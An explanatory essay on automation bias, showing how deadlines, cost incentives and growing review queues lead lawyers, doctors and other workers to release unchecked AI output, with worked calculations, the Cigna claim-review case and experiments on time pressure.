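# Time pressure, automation bias and the release of unchecked AI output

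## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports that an emergency motion the law firm filed in a New York bankruptcy case on 9 April 2026 contained inaccurate citations and misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code. Opposing counsel raised the errors, and on 18 April the firm sent the judge an apology that blamed AI for some of them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026).

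Lawyers, doctors, journalists and programmers now release a great deal of AI-written text and code. Some of it is *unchecked output*, meaning AI-generated material that people release for use without checking it. A clinic that sends out a hundred AI-drafted letters unread has released a hundred pieces of unchecked output, even if ninety-nine of them contain no mistakes. A rule that requires a check does not guarantee that anyone will do it. *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that the firm told the court it had "comprehensive policies and training requirements" in place.

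A *check* here means comparing the output with a source or test that is independent of the model that produced it. Examples are looking up a cited case in a legal database, comparing a summary of a patient's history with the record, and running new code against tests that somebody wrote without the model's help. Rereading the text to see whether it sounds right does not count, and neither does asking the same model to confirm its answer. Opening the right source may not be enough either. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of software that warns doctors about prescribing errors, cites findings of a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people followed wrong advice although they had already opened the information that contradicted it.

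*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, instead of looking for evidence oneself. It is one reason people don't carry out checks. The concept is decades older than the chatbots people now apply it to.

### Origins in aviation

By the early 1990s, airlines and regulators had handed many flight tasks to computers, including navigation, fuel planning and fault detection, largely in the hope of reducing human error. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, suspected that the computers could also lead to new kinds of mistakes. They and their colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised displays in simulated flights that gave them chances to make such mistakes. In *Automation bias*, their account of that work, they attributed the errors to a mental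 shortcut in which pilots relied on the computer's cues instead of actively checking the instruments themselves.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research, describes a later experiment with 80 students that isolates the effect better, because half of them worked without any aid. Each student flew eight simulated flights, keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressing a button at each waypoint on a map, and responding whenever a gauge entered its red zone. For the other half, a monitoring aid announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, gave no prompt for six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail but the gauges and the map never did, so students could check the aid just by glancing at another part of the screen.

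Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events for which it gave no prompt, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed its wrong instructions an average of 3.92 times out of six, and only one student never did so. The figure for missed events is strong evidence of the aid's effect, since the two groups faced identical events and differed only in having the aid. The figure for wrong instructions shows only that these errors were common in this task, because students without the aid had no such instructions to follow and so provide no comparison. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. This pattern of a better average together with a new class of error recurs in much of the later research and makes automation bias easy to overlook in summary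 figures.

Researchers long treated automation bias as separate from *complacency*, the poor monitoring of a system that seems to be working. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a single account based on attention. Complacency arises when a person's manual tasks compete with an automated one for attention. The person watches the automated task less, and each time nothing goes wrong, this seems justified. Parasuraman and Manzey saw similar lapses of attention behind automation bias, and added that people prefer the least mental effort, believe machines analyse better than they do, and work less hard when they share a task.

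*Automation bias and verification complexity*, a systematic review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), found automation bias in single tasks as well as in multitasking. These single tasks were typically diagnostic, and verifying the machine's answer was complicated. A lawyer with nothing to do but check one AI-drafted brief may therefore still be prone to the bias. Lyell and Coiera also warned that the literature was fragmented and that few studies reported whether their results differed significantly from a control condition. The finding is suggestive, but it fits AI-written text better than the cockpit account does, because reading a draft for errors is more like diagnosis than watching a gauge.

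### Errors in AI-written text

Skitka and Mosier sorted the resulting mistakes into two types, and both apply to text. A *commission error* is acting on machine output that is wrong. For example, a lawyer asks a model for a precedent and cites the nonexistent case it returns. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a doctor prescribes a drug after reading an AI summary of the patient's record that leaves out an allergy to it.

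The lawyer's imaginary precedent is a *fabrication*, content that a model invents and presents as fact. Fabrications are commonly called "hallucinations", which Sullivan & Cromwell's letter defined as cases in which AI tools "fabricate case citations, misquote authorities or generate non-existent legal sources". An invented quotation from a real judgment is also a fabrication, and is harder to catch because a reader who looks up the case will find it. Commission errors can also occur without fabrication. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in the treatment of infectious diseases, anticipates that doctors will follow a model's advice to start antiretroviral drugs too early in certain patients with HIV. In that example, the model recommends real drugs and a standard treatment, but at the wrong time.

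Omission errors have drawn less public attention, probably because they are not visible in the output. Opposing counsel can search for a cited case and discover that it does not exist, but nothing in a summary shows that a sentence is missing.

AI-generated text is harder to check than an alarm or a score. An alarm conveys one piece of information, which participants in Skitka's experiment could confirm or refute with one glance at a gauge. A risk score is a single number. In a legal brief with 30 citations, the reader must check whether each case exists, whether the court and date are right, whether the quotation matches the original and whether the ruling supports the argument. That is 120 checks, and missing even one may leave a fabrication in the filed brief.

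The text also doesn't show a reviewer where to look for errors. A language model writes about an invented court case the same way it writes about a real one, with plausible parties, a volume and page number, and a confident summary of the holding. Human drafts tend to get rougher where the writer was unsure or in a hurry, and editors learn to slow down there, but a model's draft may be equally smooth throughout.

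Fluent writing may well lead readers to trust AI output, but the evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a recent review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the idea plausible and reports that none of the studies it identified had tested it directly. There is better evidence that people rely on AI output because verifying it takes effort.

### The overturn rate

To measure automation bias, an experimenter needs to know what people would have decided without the machine. One method is to have participants give a judgment, see the machine's advice, and then give a final judgment. The *overturn rate* is how often wrong advice changes a correct initial judgment to an incorrect one.

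The definition leaves open what to divide by, and the choice matters a good deal. Imagine 100 yes-or-no decisions that turn out as follows.

| First judgment | AI advice | Final decision | Number of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 40 |
| right | wrong | right | 12 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 8 |
| wrong | right | right | 25 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 5 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 10 |

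Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in 8 cases, which is 8% of all 100 decisions but 40% of the 20 cases in which a person who was right received wrong advice. Published figures often use all decisions as the denominator. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 7% for pathologists, which is 38 overturned judgments out of all 560 that the participants made with AI support. It does not mean that pathologists resisted wrong advice 93% of the time.

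The 40% measures how readily people give way when they are right and the machine is wrong, while the 8% measures the resulting damage, which also depends on how often the machine is wrong. If a better model gave the same people wrong advice in only 5 of the cases where they were right, and they gave way just as readily, the share of all decisions would drop from 8% to 2% even though nobody had become more careful.

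Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) compare many such measures in *Under what influence*. They are wary of the narrower denominator because it rests on fewer cases, which makes the estimates less precise. Their own index of automation bias divides the odds of giving up a correct judgment by the odds of keeping it when the advice is wrong. In the table that is (8/92) ÷ (12/88), or about 0.64. A value above 1 would mean that people gave up correct judgments more often than they kept them.

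The table also shows why the overturn rate should not be used alone. People were right 60 times before the advice and 77 times after it, because the advice led them to correct 25 mistakes and make 8 new ones. An employer might accept 8 new mistakes for that overall gain, even if a patient affected by one of them might not.

People who judge the same case twice sometimes change their answer for no particular reason. Attributing every change to the advice therefore overstates its effect, so an experiment also needs to have people repeat the task without advice for comparison.

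### Weight of advice

Many judgments are estimates on a scale, such as a percentage or a dose, and a person can move part of the way towards the advice. For these, psychologists use the *weight of advice*, which Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer introduced in 1997:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose someone first estimates 40, sees a machine's estimate of 60, and settles on 55. They have moved 15 of the 20 points towards the machine's estimate, so the weight of advice is 15/20 = 0.75. The final answer is one quarter their own estimate and three quarters the machine's (0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 60 = 55). A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely.

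The formula can give values below 0 or above 1. A final answer of 35 would give −0.25, a move away from the advice, and a final answer of 65 would give 1.25. Researchers often trim such values to 0 or 1, which, as Rosbach and colleagues note, can distort the average. When the advice equals the initial estimate, the formula is undefined because it divides by zero.

Earlier research summarised by Rosbach and colleagues found that people move about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average. Moving about half of the way is generally reasonable when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate, because errors in two independent estimates partly cancel. By that standard, most people give advice too little weight. General practitioners who received AI estimates of cancer risk moved about 54% of the way towards them, which is close to half.

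Giving advice a high weight can therefore make an estimate better or worse. The person who moved from 40 to 55 has a weight of 0.75 whatever the true value is. If it is 58, the move cut the error from 18 points to 3, but if it is 38, the move raised the error from 2 points to 17. Campagner and colleagues object mainly that the measure does not distinguish changes for the better from changes for the worse. A high weight is evidence of automation bias only when the advice was further from the truth than the person's own estimate.

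The weight of advice is also of little use for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to include a citation in a brief. The overturn rate is hard to apply to drafting because a lawyer who asks a model for precedents usually has no list beforehand, so there is no first judgment for the model to overturn. A comparison group without the tool, as in Skitka's experiment, is more informative for this kind of work.

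Both measures also capture only results. Someone who accepts correct advice without looking anything up will score well on the overturn rate but will still have released unchecked output. To detect this, researchers have to record whether people consult the source. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that in studies that did so, for example by logging whether participants opened drug references, people who verified more made fewer commission errors.

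### Why a check goes missing

Automation bias means that a person missed an AI error because they trusted the system. A check can also be missing for other reasons, which need different remedies, so the term does not fit every AI error that goes uncaught.

Sometimes a reviewer fails to look up every citation only because the deadline leaves too little time. In that case, a later deadline or a smaller workload should lead the reviewer to check them all, even if their opinion of the tool stays the same.

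By contrast, a reviewer who trusts the tool too much would not open the database even with a free afternoon, because the tool has been right so far. Extra time would do little to help. Asking people whether they trust the tool is a poor test of whether excess trust is the cause, since people's beliefs don't always match their behaviour. The students in Skitka's experiment followed most of the aid's wrong instructions, yet in a questionnaire afterwards they estimated its reliability at only about 82%, when it was 94%. Campagner and colleagues therefore distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour an observer can count.

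Output may also go unchecked because nobody was assigned to check it. For example, a junior lawyer assumes the partner will verify the citations, the partner assumes the junior lawyer already has, and both sign. This can happen even if neither is rushed or too trusting. More time or scepticism would not address the problem, but making one person responsible for looking up the citations might be enough.

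These causes can act together. A hurried reviewer has to skip some checks, and may skip those on the output they trust most. An experiment can isolate the effect of time pressure by varying the deadline while keeping the tool and the assignment of tasks fixed. The causes are seldom separable in a real incident, because a fabricated citation in an emergency motion looks the same whichever cause led to it.

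## Why checks are cut when output rises faster than review capacity

Checking competes with other work for a person's time, so how much of it people do depends partly on what they gain by it. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the output contains an error, d is the chance that the check finds it, L is the loss if someone releases the error, and c is the cost of the check. The left side is the average loss that the check prevents.

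In an invented example, a lawyer has an AI-drafted brief in which each citation has a 2% chance of being false. Looking up a false citation exposes it nine times out of ten, and filing one costs the firm and its client an average of $10,000. Each lookup therefore prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.9 × $10,000 = $180. A lookup takes four minutes, or $20 of the lawyer's time at $300 an hour, so the firm should want the lawyer to check every citation.

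The lookup may not be worthwhile for the lawyer personally. Suppose the firm and the client bear four-fifths of any loss, and only one false citation in four is ever discovered. The lookup then saves the lawyer an average of $180 × 1/5 × 1/4 = $9, but still takes $20 of time. Even a lawyer who knows exactly how unreliable the draft is may therefore have no personal financial reason to check it.

A deadline raises the cost of checking. The lookup still takes four minutes, but in the last hour before filing, the lawyer needs those minutes to finish the argument. If that work is worth $60 a minute, the lookup costs $240, and even a lawyer who bore the whole loss from an error would skip it.

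The formula treats a check as all or nothing, but a reviewer can also choose how long to look. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely than the last to turn up an error. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix before release, and 600 minutes to fix afterwards. The reviewer should stop when the chance of releasing an error has fallen to 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. That means spending about 12 minutes on a draft with a 10% chance of an error and about four on a draft with a 2% chance, which leaves the same 0.85% risk in each. A better model therefore saves time but does not make the released work more accurate until it errs in fewer than 0.85% of drafts, when checking is no longer worth the time.

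If the reviewer bears only 60 of the 600 minutes, the stopping point rises to 5 / (60 − 10), or 10%, and the reviewer would release either draft unread.

An organisation also needs evidence that its model is good enough to use without review. Lijo calculates that the organisation would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%.

Lijo tested parts of this model on an AI reviewer, so the results are not direct evidence about people. When the reviewer knew the true error rate of the drafts, it checked either everything or nothing, switching near the error rate at which checking became worthwhile. Its decision depended on the error rate it believed, which is the relevant value of p. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through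 in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

### Thirty citations and one hour

The hypothetical brief has 30 citations. If each has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Checking them all at four minutes each takes two hours.

With one hour left, the lawyer can check 15 of the 30 citations. Even if those checks catch every false citation, the chance that the other 15 include one is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%. If the checks catch only 90% of false citations, the chance that the brief contains one is about 28%. In both cases, checking half the citations removes less than half of the risk that the brief contains a false one.

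Longer drafts increase the risk. With 60 citations and the same hour, 45 go unchecked and the remaining risk is about 60%. A lawyer could remove that risk by deleting every citation there was no time to look up. The brief would be thinner, and the lawyer would have to give up text that looks finished, but this is often the easiest option an hour before a deadline.

### The review queue

*Review capacity* is the number of items that the available people can check properly in a given time. A software team might have one reviewer who spends 45 minutes on each proposed change, so ten changes fill a 7.5-hour working day. If the team adopts an AI tool and starts producing twenty changes a day, the reviewer can get through them all in the same hours only by spending an average of 22.5 minutes on each.

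Halving the review time per change can more than double the share of errors missed. Suppose, using Lijo's search model, that a reviewer needs 20 minutes on average to find an error. The reviewer would miss about 11% of errors in 45 minutes and about 32% in 22.5 minutes. With twice as many changes, about six times as many errors would get through.

The team could keep the 45 minutes and let the queue grow. The backlog would increase by ten changes a day and reach 200 after 20 working days, which would take the reviewer another 20 days to clear if no new ones arrived. The team could also hire a second reviewer, or hold output at ten changes a day and lose much of the gain from the tool. A manager will quickly notice the effects of any of these choices. Shorter reviews are much harder to notice, because a weekly report that counts 100 reviewed changes looks the same however long each review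 took. This is probably why teams so easily end up with shorter reviews, even when nobody has decided that less review is acceptable.

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the share of output that automatic tests and human reviewers can check when volume outgrows capacity. If automatic tests can check a fifth of the output and reviewers have time for half of the rest, the share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. If volume then doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, the share drops to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%. The formula does not give the error rate of the unchecked output, which could be low if reviewers are good at choosing what to skip.

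Whether output outgrows review capacity depends on how much cheaper it is to generate material than to check it. *VEX-Bench* (2026) measured this gap for misinformation articles. Generating an article with the model Sonnet 4.5 cost 1.38 US cents on average, and having an AI agent fact-check it with web searches cost 17.89 cents, about 13 times as much. For two cheaper models, the ratio was above 100. These ratios are for machine checking of deliberately misleading articles, so they would not carry over to a lawyer's or an editor's time. But they do show that cheaper generation widens the gap when the cost of searching for evidence stays the same.

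*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this gap. In the model, computing power and accumulated knowledge lower the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result rises with the scarcity of experts and the time it takes to learn whether the work was sound. Organisations can still deploy AI despite this bottleneck, and those that deploy without verifying benefit. This prediction is theoretical and assumes that the two costs continue to diverge.

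Firms do not always have to cut checks when output rises. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which deals with regulated firms, argues that an AI tool is worth buying even with full review if checking an answer costs much less than producing it, as with extracting fields from a form. If checking costs nearly as much as producing, the tool is not worth buying with full review, and a firm that buys it anyway can get the expected savings only by reviewing less.

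### Costs passed to recipients

When an author skips a check, the work often moves to somebody else. Lijo compares two imaginary analysts who each receive an AI-drafted page of company figures containing two mistakes. One checks it against the companies' filings, corrects it and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. Measured by time alone, the second analyst is far more productive, but the 28 minutes saved become later work for whoever finds the wrong figures.

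Skipping a check can create more work for others than it saves. If the lawyer in the invented example skips the full two-hour check and sends the brief to five people who each look up every citation, they spend ten hours in total. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) similarly argues that a research paper's author structures an argument once, while every reader or reviewer who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it separately.

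Recipients may also skip the checks, each assuming that someone else has done them. Either way, the author records fewer hours, and an employer that measures only hours per document will see the unchecked brief as the better result.

### How shortcuts become normal procedure

Safety researchers described this kind of trade-off long before language models existed. *The ETTO Principle* (Hollnagel, 2013) calls it the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. People and organisations practically always trade the time and effort they spend preparing an activity against what they spend doing it, and they cannot maximise both. They favour efficiency when output has priority and thoroughness when safety or quality does.

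Hollnagel lists the rules of thumb people use to trade thoroughness for efficiency, among them "Normally OK, no need to check" and "Will be checked by someone else". Small time savings can be valuable when volume is high. In his example, an air traffic controller handling 50 arrivals an hour makes about 700 radio transmissions, and saving one second on each frees more than 11 minutes. Without these savings, the controller might not keep up.

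Hollnagel therefore regards these trade-offs as normal and necessary, and stresses that they nearly always succeed. Their success also makes them dangerous. Hollnagel retells a case from a 1931 book on industrial accidents, in which a circular-saw operator lost a thumb after pushing a board past the blade by hand. The rules required a push stick, but the operator had done this about twenty times a day for three months, more than 1,500 times in all, without being hurt.

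The lawyer who checks 15 of 30 citations would be similarly reassured. About 26% of such briefs contain a false citation. If someone notices the error in one in five of those, the chance of trouble is about 5% per brief, and the chance of filing ten in a row without any is nearly 60%. On average, two or three of the ten would contain a false citation. After ten briefs without trouble, the lawyer might reasonably conclude that checking half the citations was enough and check only a third next time.

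*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) explains how a whole organisation can drift towards unsafe work. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial safety at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, described work as having three limits: bankruptcy, unbearable workload, and the point where work is no longer safe or acceptable. Managers demand efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier methods to avoid overload. Both pressures push practice towards the limit of safe operation, and people may not learn where that limit is until they cross it.

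Extra layers of protection can hide a gradual decline in checking. Rasmussen argued that when several defences guard against the same accident, breaching one has no immediate visible effect. An associate who stops looking up citations sees no harm while a partner still spot-checks them, and the partner can likewise stop without seeing harm if the associate is careful. Each can relax safely only if the other keeps checking, which neither can easily see. Rasmussen found this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, where the people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and timetable had each made decisions to save money or time that were sensible within their own area.

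Written rules offer limited protection because, according to Rasmussen, people almost never follow them exactly. Civil servants who want to strike without stopping work obey every rule. After an accident, it is therefore easy to find and blame someone who broke a rule by following established practice.

Hollnagel and Rasmussen offer plausible explanations of why an office with a checking policy might gradually stop checking, but the evidence for them is mostly retrospective. Rasmussen relied on court reports from disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl. Investigators seldom examine organisations that drifted without an accident or never drifted, so their reports do not show how common drift is. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift in a computer simulation, which shows that the account is coherent, but not that it is true of any particular workplace.

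### Cigna's claim reviews

A well-documented example of very fast review predates generative AI. Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on the insurer Cigna's PxDx system. Software checked whether the diagnosis on each claim was one for which Cigna considered the procedure necessary. If not, the claim went to one of Cigna's doctors for denial.

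According to internal documents that ProPublica reviewed, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patient files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. The company sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled.

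At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Spending even five minutes on each claim would take 25,000 hours, the full-time work of more than 70 doctors over the two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors.

The case also fits the cost model. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests in question. Cigna had found it cheaper to pay such claims than to review them, but PxDx made refusing them cheap. A mistaken denial cost the insurer little unless the patient appealed, and one Cigna document estimated that only 5% would. One patient, a doctor, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer ruled that it had been necessary.

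Cigna disputes much of this account. It called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a later statement, Cigna said PxDx used simple code matching, without algorithms or AI, covered about 50 low-cost procedures, and automatically paid 94% of the claims it handled. It added that reviews took place only after treatment, that savings went to its clients, and that its doctors had no incentive to deny claims.

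A congressional committee asked Cigna for documents in May 2023, ProPublica reported, when state and federal regulators were already examining the practice. Patients also sued in California. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their claims for denied benefits but let parts of the case go ahead (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead*, 2025). The surviving claims concern Cigna's duties to plan members and California's unfair competition law. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. By August 2026 no court had decided whether the reviews were adequate, and lawyers were still questioning witnesses. Under the schedule in *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action would run until March 2027.

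If the internal figures are right, the required human review had shrunk to almost nothing, though doctors still signed every case. It is unclear from the figures how much the scorecards contributed. A scorecard that counts cases can work as a *throughput target* (a required number of items per hour, day or person), but ProPublica did not report a minimum that doctors had to reach. Batch signing would have allowed the same speed without any scorecard.

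### AI mandates and time for checking

Some employers now set targets for AI use. *When Less Is More* (2026) studied a firm that opened an AI assistant to its staff on 1 March 2025. By the end of the month, only 14.8% of employees had tried it. On 31 March the firm began requiring 200 queries from each employee, and the share who had used the assistant rose sharply. The study treats these first uses as experimentation and examines whether employees were integrating the tool into their work or generating queries to meet the target. Either way, a query count rewards employees for producing AI output but not for checking it.

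Other mandates set a target for output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that told its staff to double their productivity with AI coding tools. The goal eventually became attainable, partly because the company changed how it reviewed code, and human attention became the new bottleneck. This is direct evidence of the queue problem, but it comes from a single company.

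Expectations can rise without a formal target. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a 200-person technology company for eight months and interviewed employees more than 40 times. Employees with AI tools worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. Ye told Laura Counts of the university's business school that "what was once extra effort becomes standard performance". Ye also warned that constant switching could increase errors, but the published account gives no error counts.

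Evidence that such pressure reduces checking comes mainly from workers' own accounts. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work. In written answers, 44 cited lack of time as a reason for not thinking critically about the output. One, a sales worker, wrote, "I must reach a certain quota daily or risk losing my job." Another 11 did not see thinking critically about the output as part of their job, including a marketing writer who left verification to colleagues. More people, 83, gave answers that reflected trust in the tool or reliance on it. These counts are a poor guide to how much each cause matters, because critical thinking in this survey covers more than checking and people may not know why they skipped something.

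*Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) found something similar among participants in hackathons, where teams build software against a short deadline. Some preferred to accept AI-written code in small pieces they could review, but said that under pressure they accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny.

Survey results on how often employees check AI output are inconsistent. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) reports that 35% of more than 1,000 US workers rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. BetaNews' *Almost 40 percent of AI time savings lost to fixing low-quality output* reports that 77% of daily AI users in a survey by the software company Workday said they review AI work at least as carefully as human work. The two surveys used different samples and questions, and both sponsors sell software to employers or job seekers. Reported checking can also be superficial.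 In a survey of 1,000 business decision-makers that Onrec reported, 99% said they spend some time each week checking AI output, but for 18% this included quick sense checks, which may involve no outside source.

There is little data on whether employers set aside time for checking. The Workday survey found that employers had updated fewer than half of job roles to reflect AI. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the survey's summary described employees as having to reconcile faster output with unchanged expectations of accuracy. In *AI at Work* (2026), a survey by the consultancy BCG, office staff without managerial duties reported getting the least guidance on how to use the time AI saves. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues that companies often budget for AI licences before they budget for verification, and compares this to adding machines to a factory without adding inspectors.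 The surveys are compatible with that claim, but they measured job descriptions and guidance, and an employer could leave both unchanged and still give staff enough time to check.

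## What experiments show about time pressure

Experiments that vary the time limit can come closer than surveys to settling how much time pressure matters. Several research teams have run them, and their results conflict.

### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

The experiment closest to professional work is the pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues, the source of the 7% overturn rate described earlier. Genetic tests on a tumour need a sample with enough tumour DNA, so pathologists estimate by eye what percentage of the cells in a slice of tissue are cancerous. Counting the cells would be more accurate but takes too long for routine use. If the estimate is too high, a laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour DNA and miss a mutation.

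The 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, first estimated this percentage alone on 20 images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate shown. In each round they judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working model without deliberately added errors. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

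An estimate of the share of tumour cells counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true share, because one method of DNA sequencing needs at least 25%. Participants switched from a correct estimate to an incorrect one after wrong AI advice in 19 of the 280 judgments with a countdown and in 19 of the 280 without one. Even if every judgment were independent, an experiment of this size could not reliably detect a rise from 7% to 11%.

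The countdown made the experts rely more on the AI. On average, they moved 48% of the way towards its estimate without the countdown and 54% with it, a statistically significant difference. Greater reliance doesn't necessarily overturn more judgments, because a judgment counts as overturned only if the estimate crosses the 25% line. Suppose the true figure is 20%, an expert working alone estimates 18%, and the AI estimates 40%. Moving 48% of the way gives 28.6%, and moving 54% gives 29.9%. Both count as one overturned judgment, although the estimate made under the countdown is further from the true figure.

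Among the overturned judgments, the average error was 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, and suggest greater reliance as the reason. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence on reliance, because they did not test the difference for significance, and with 19 widely varying cases in each condition, a gap of eight points could easily be due to chance. The average increase in reliance also looks too small to explain the gap, since it adds only 1.3 points to the error in the example above.

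The AI may have offset some of the harm done by the countdown. The countdown raised the experts' average error from 13.6 points to 15.3 when they worked alone, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 when they had the AI. Hurried experts with the AI therefore did better on average than unhurried experts without it. The AI's overall benefit was statistically significant, but its apparent protection against time pressure was not (p = 0.46), so the evidence for that protection is only suggestive.

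### Puzzles and hotel reviews

Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier experiments with conflicting results. People depended more on automation under time limits in a 2008 study by Rice and colleagues, but relied on it less when time was critical in a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) got two different results from the same task in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants prescribed medicines for imaginary aliens, using a list of symptoms and a set of rules on the screen. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior but workable one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the recommendation along with the puzzle, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer. In the timed conditions, a 60-second countdown for each puzzle turned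 red at zero, but participants could carry on.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with timers on in every other shift. Participants who saw the AI's recommendation first gave the same answer as the AI on 51% of its inferior or wrong recommendations without timers and 56% with them, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.13). However, after one timed shift, people kept up the faster pace without timers, so the untimed shifts were a poor comparison. If the same happens in offices, people could keep checking less after a rushed month ends, though a few minutes of puzzles is weak evidence for that.

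Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 people worked a single 20-minute session either with or without timers. This time, the timers significantly increased agreement with flawed recommendations among people who saw the AI's recommendation before answering. These participants worked faster than those who had to answer first and were about as accurate overall, so average accuracy did not reveal the problem, as with Skitka's monitoring aid. Haste alone may explain some of the increase, because a hurried person can reach the AI's wrong answer without its help, and the experiment did not record what participants would have answered alone.

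Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented. They recorded each participant's first answer to a review, then showed an AI's verdict and let the participant change the answer. The AI was right on half of the reviews. A correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus, but for a third of the reviews participants had to give it within 30 seconds to get the bonus. Depending on their group, participants saw the verdict alone, with certain words highlighted, or with an explanation written by ChatGPT.

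Time pressure slightly lowered accuracy and did the most harm in the group that read ChatGPT's explanations. Those participants more often gave up a correct judgment after wrong advice and less often corrected a mistake after right advice. They seem more likely to have become worse at telling good advice from bad than to have just followed the AI, because following it would have led them to correct more mistakes. However, one participant said of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

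Participants spent about 20 seconds on each timed review and 30 on each of the others, which means many of them hurried more than the limit required. The extra seconds might not have helped, because people identify fake reviews in this collection only 55% of the time and have nothing to look up. In another part of the experiment, where each wrong answer cost participants 80 cents, they took 40% longer over their first judgments, but their accuracy hardly changed.

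### Wrong answers from a chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender."

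Across three experiments with 1,372 participants, people consulted a chatbot about half of the time. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it in 73.2% of trials. That figure includes people who would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. In the first experiment, participants without a chatbot answered 45.8% of questions correctly, while those with access to one answered 31.5% correctly when it was wrong. This drop of about 14 percentage points is a better measure of the harm done by the chatbot's wrong answers.

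The second experiment tested time pressure on 485 people. About half had 30 seconds per question, and the rest had no limit. On a question that everyone had to answer without the chatbot, the limit cut the share of correct answers from 46.9% to 32.6%. But people who consulted the chatbot on other questions followed its wrong answers about equally often in both groups, 74.6% of the time without the limit and 72.3% with it. They followed its right answers less often under the limit, 67.4% of the time compared with 80.3% without it.

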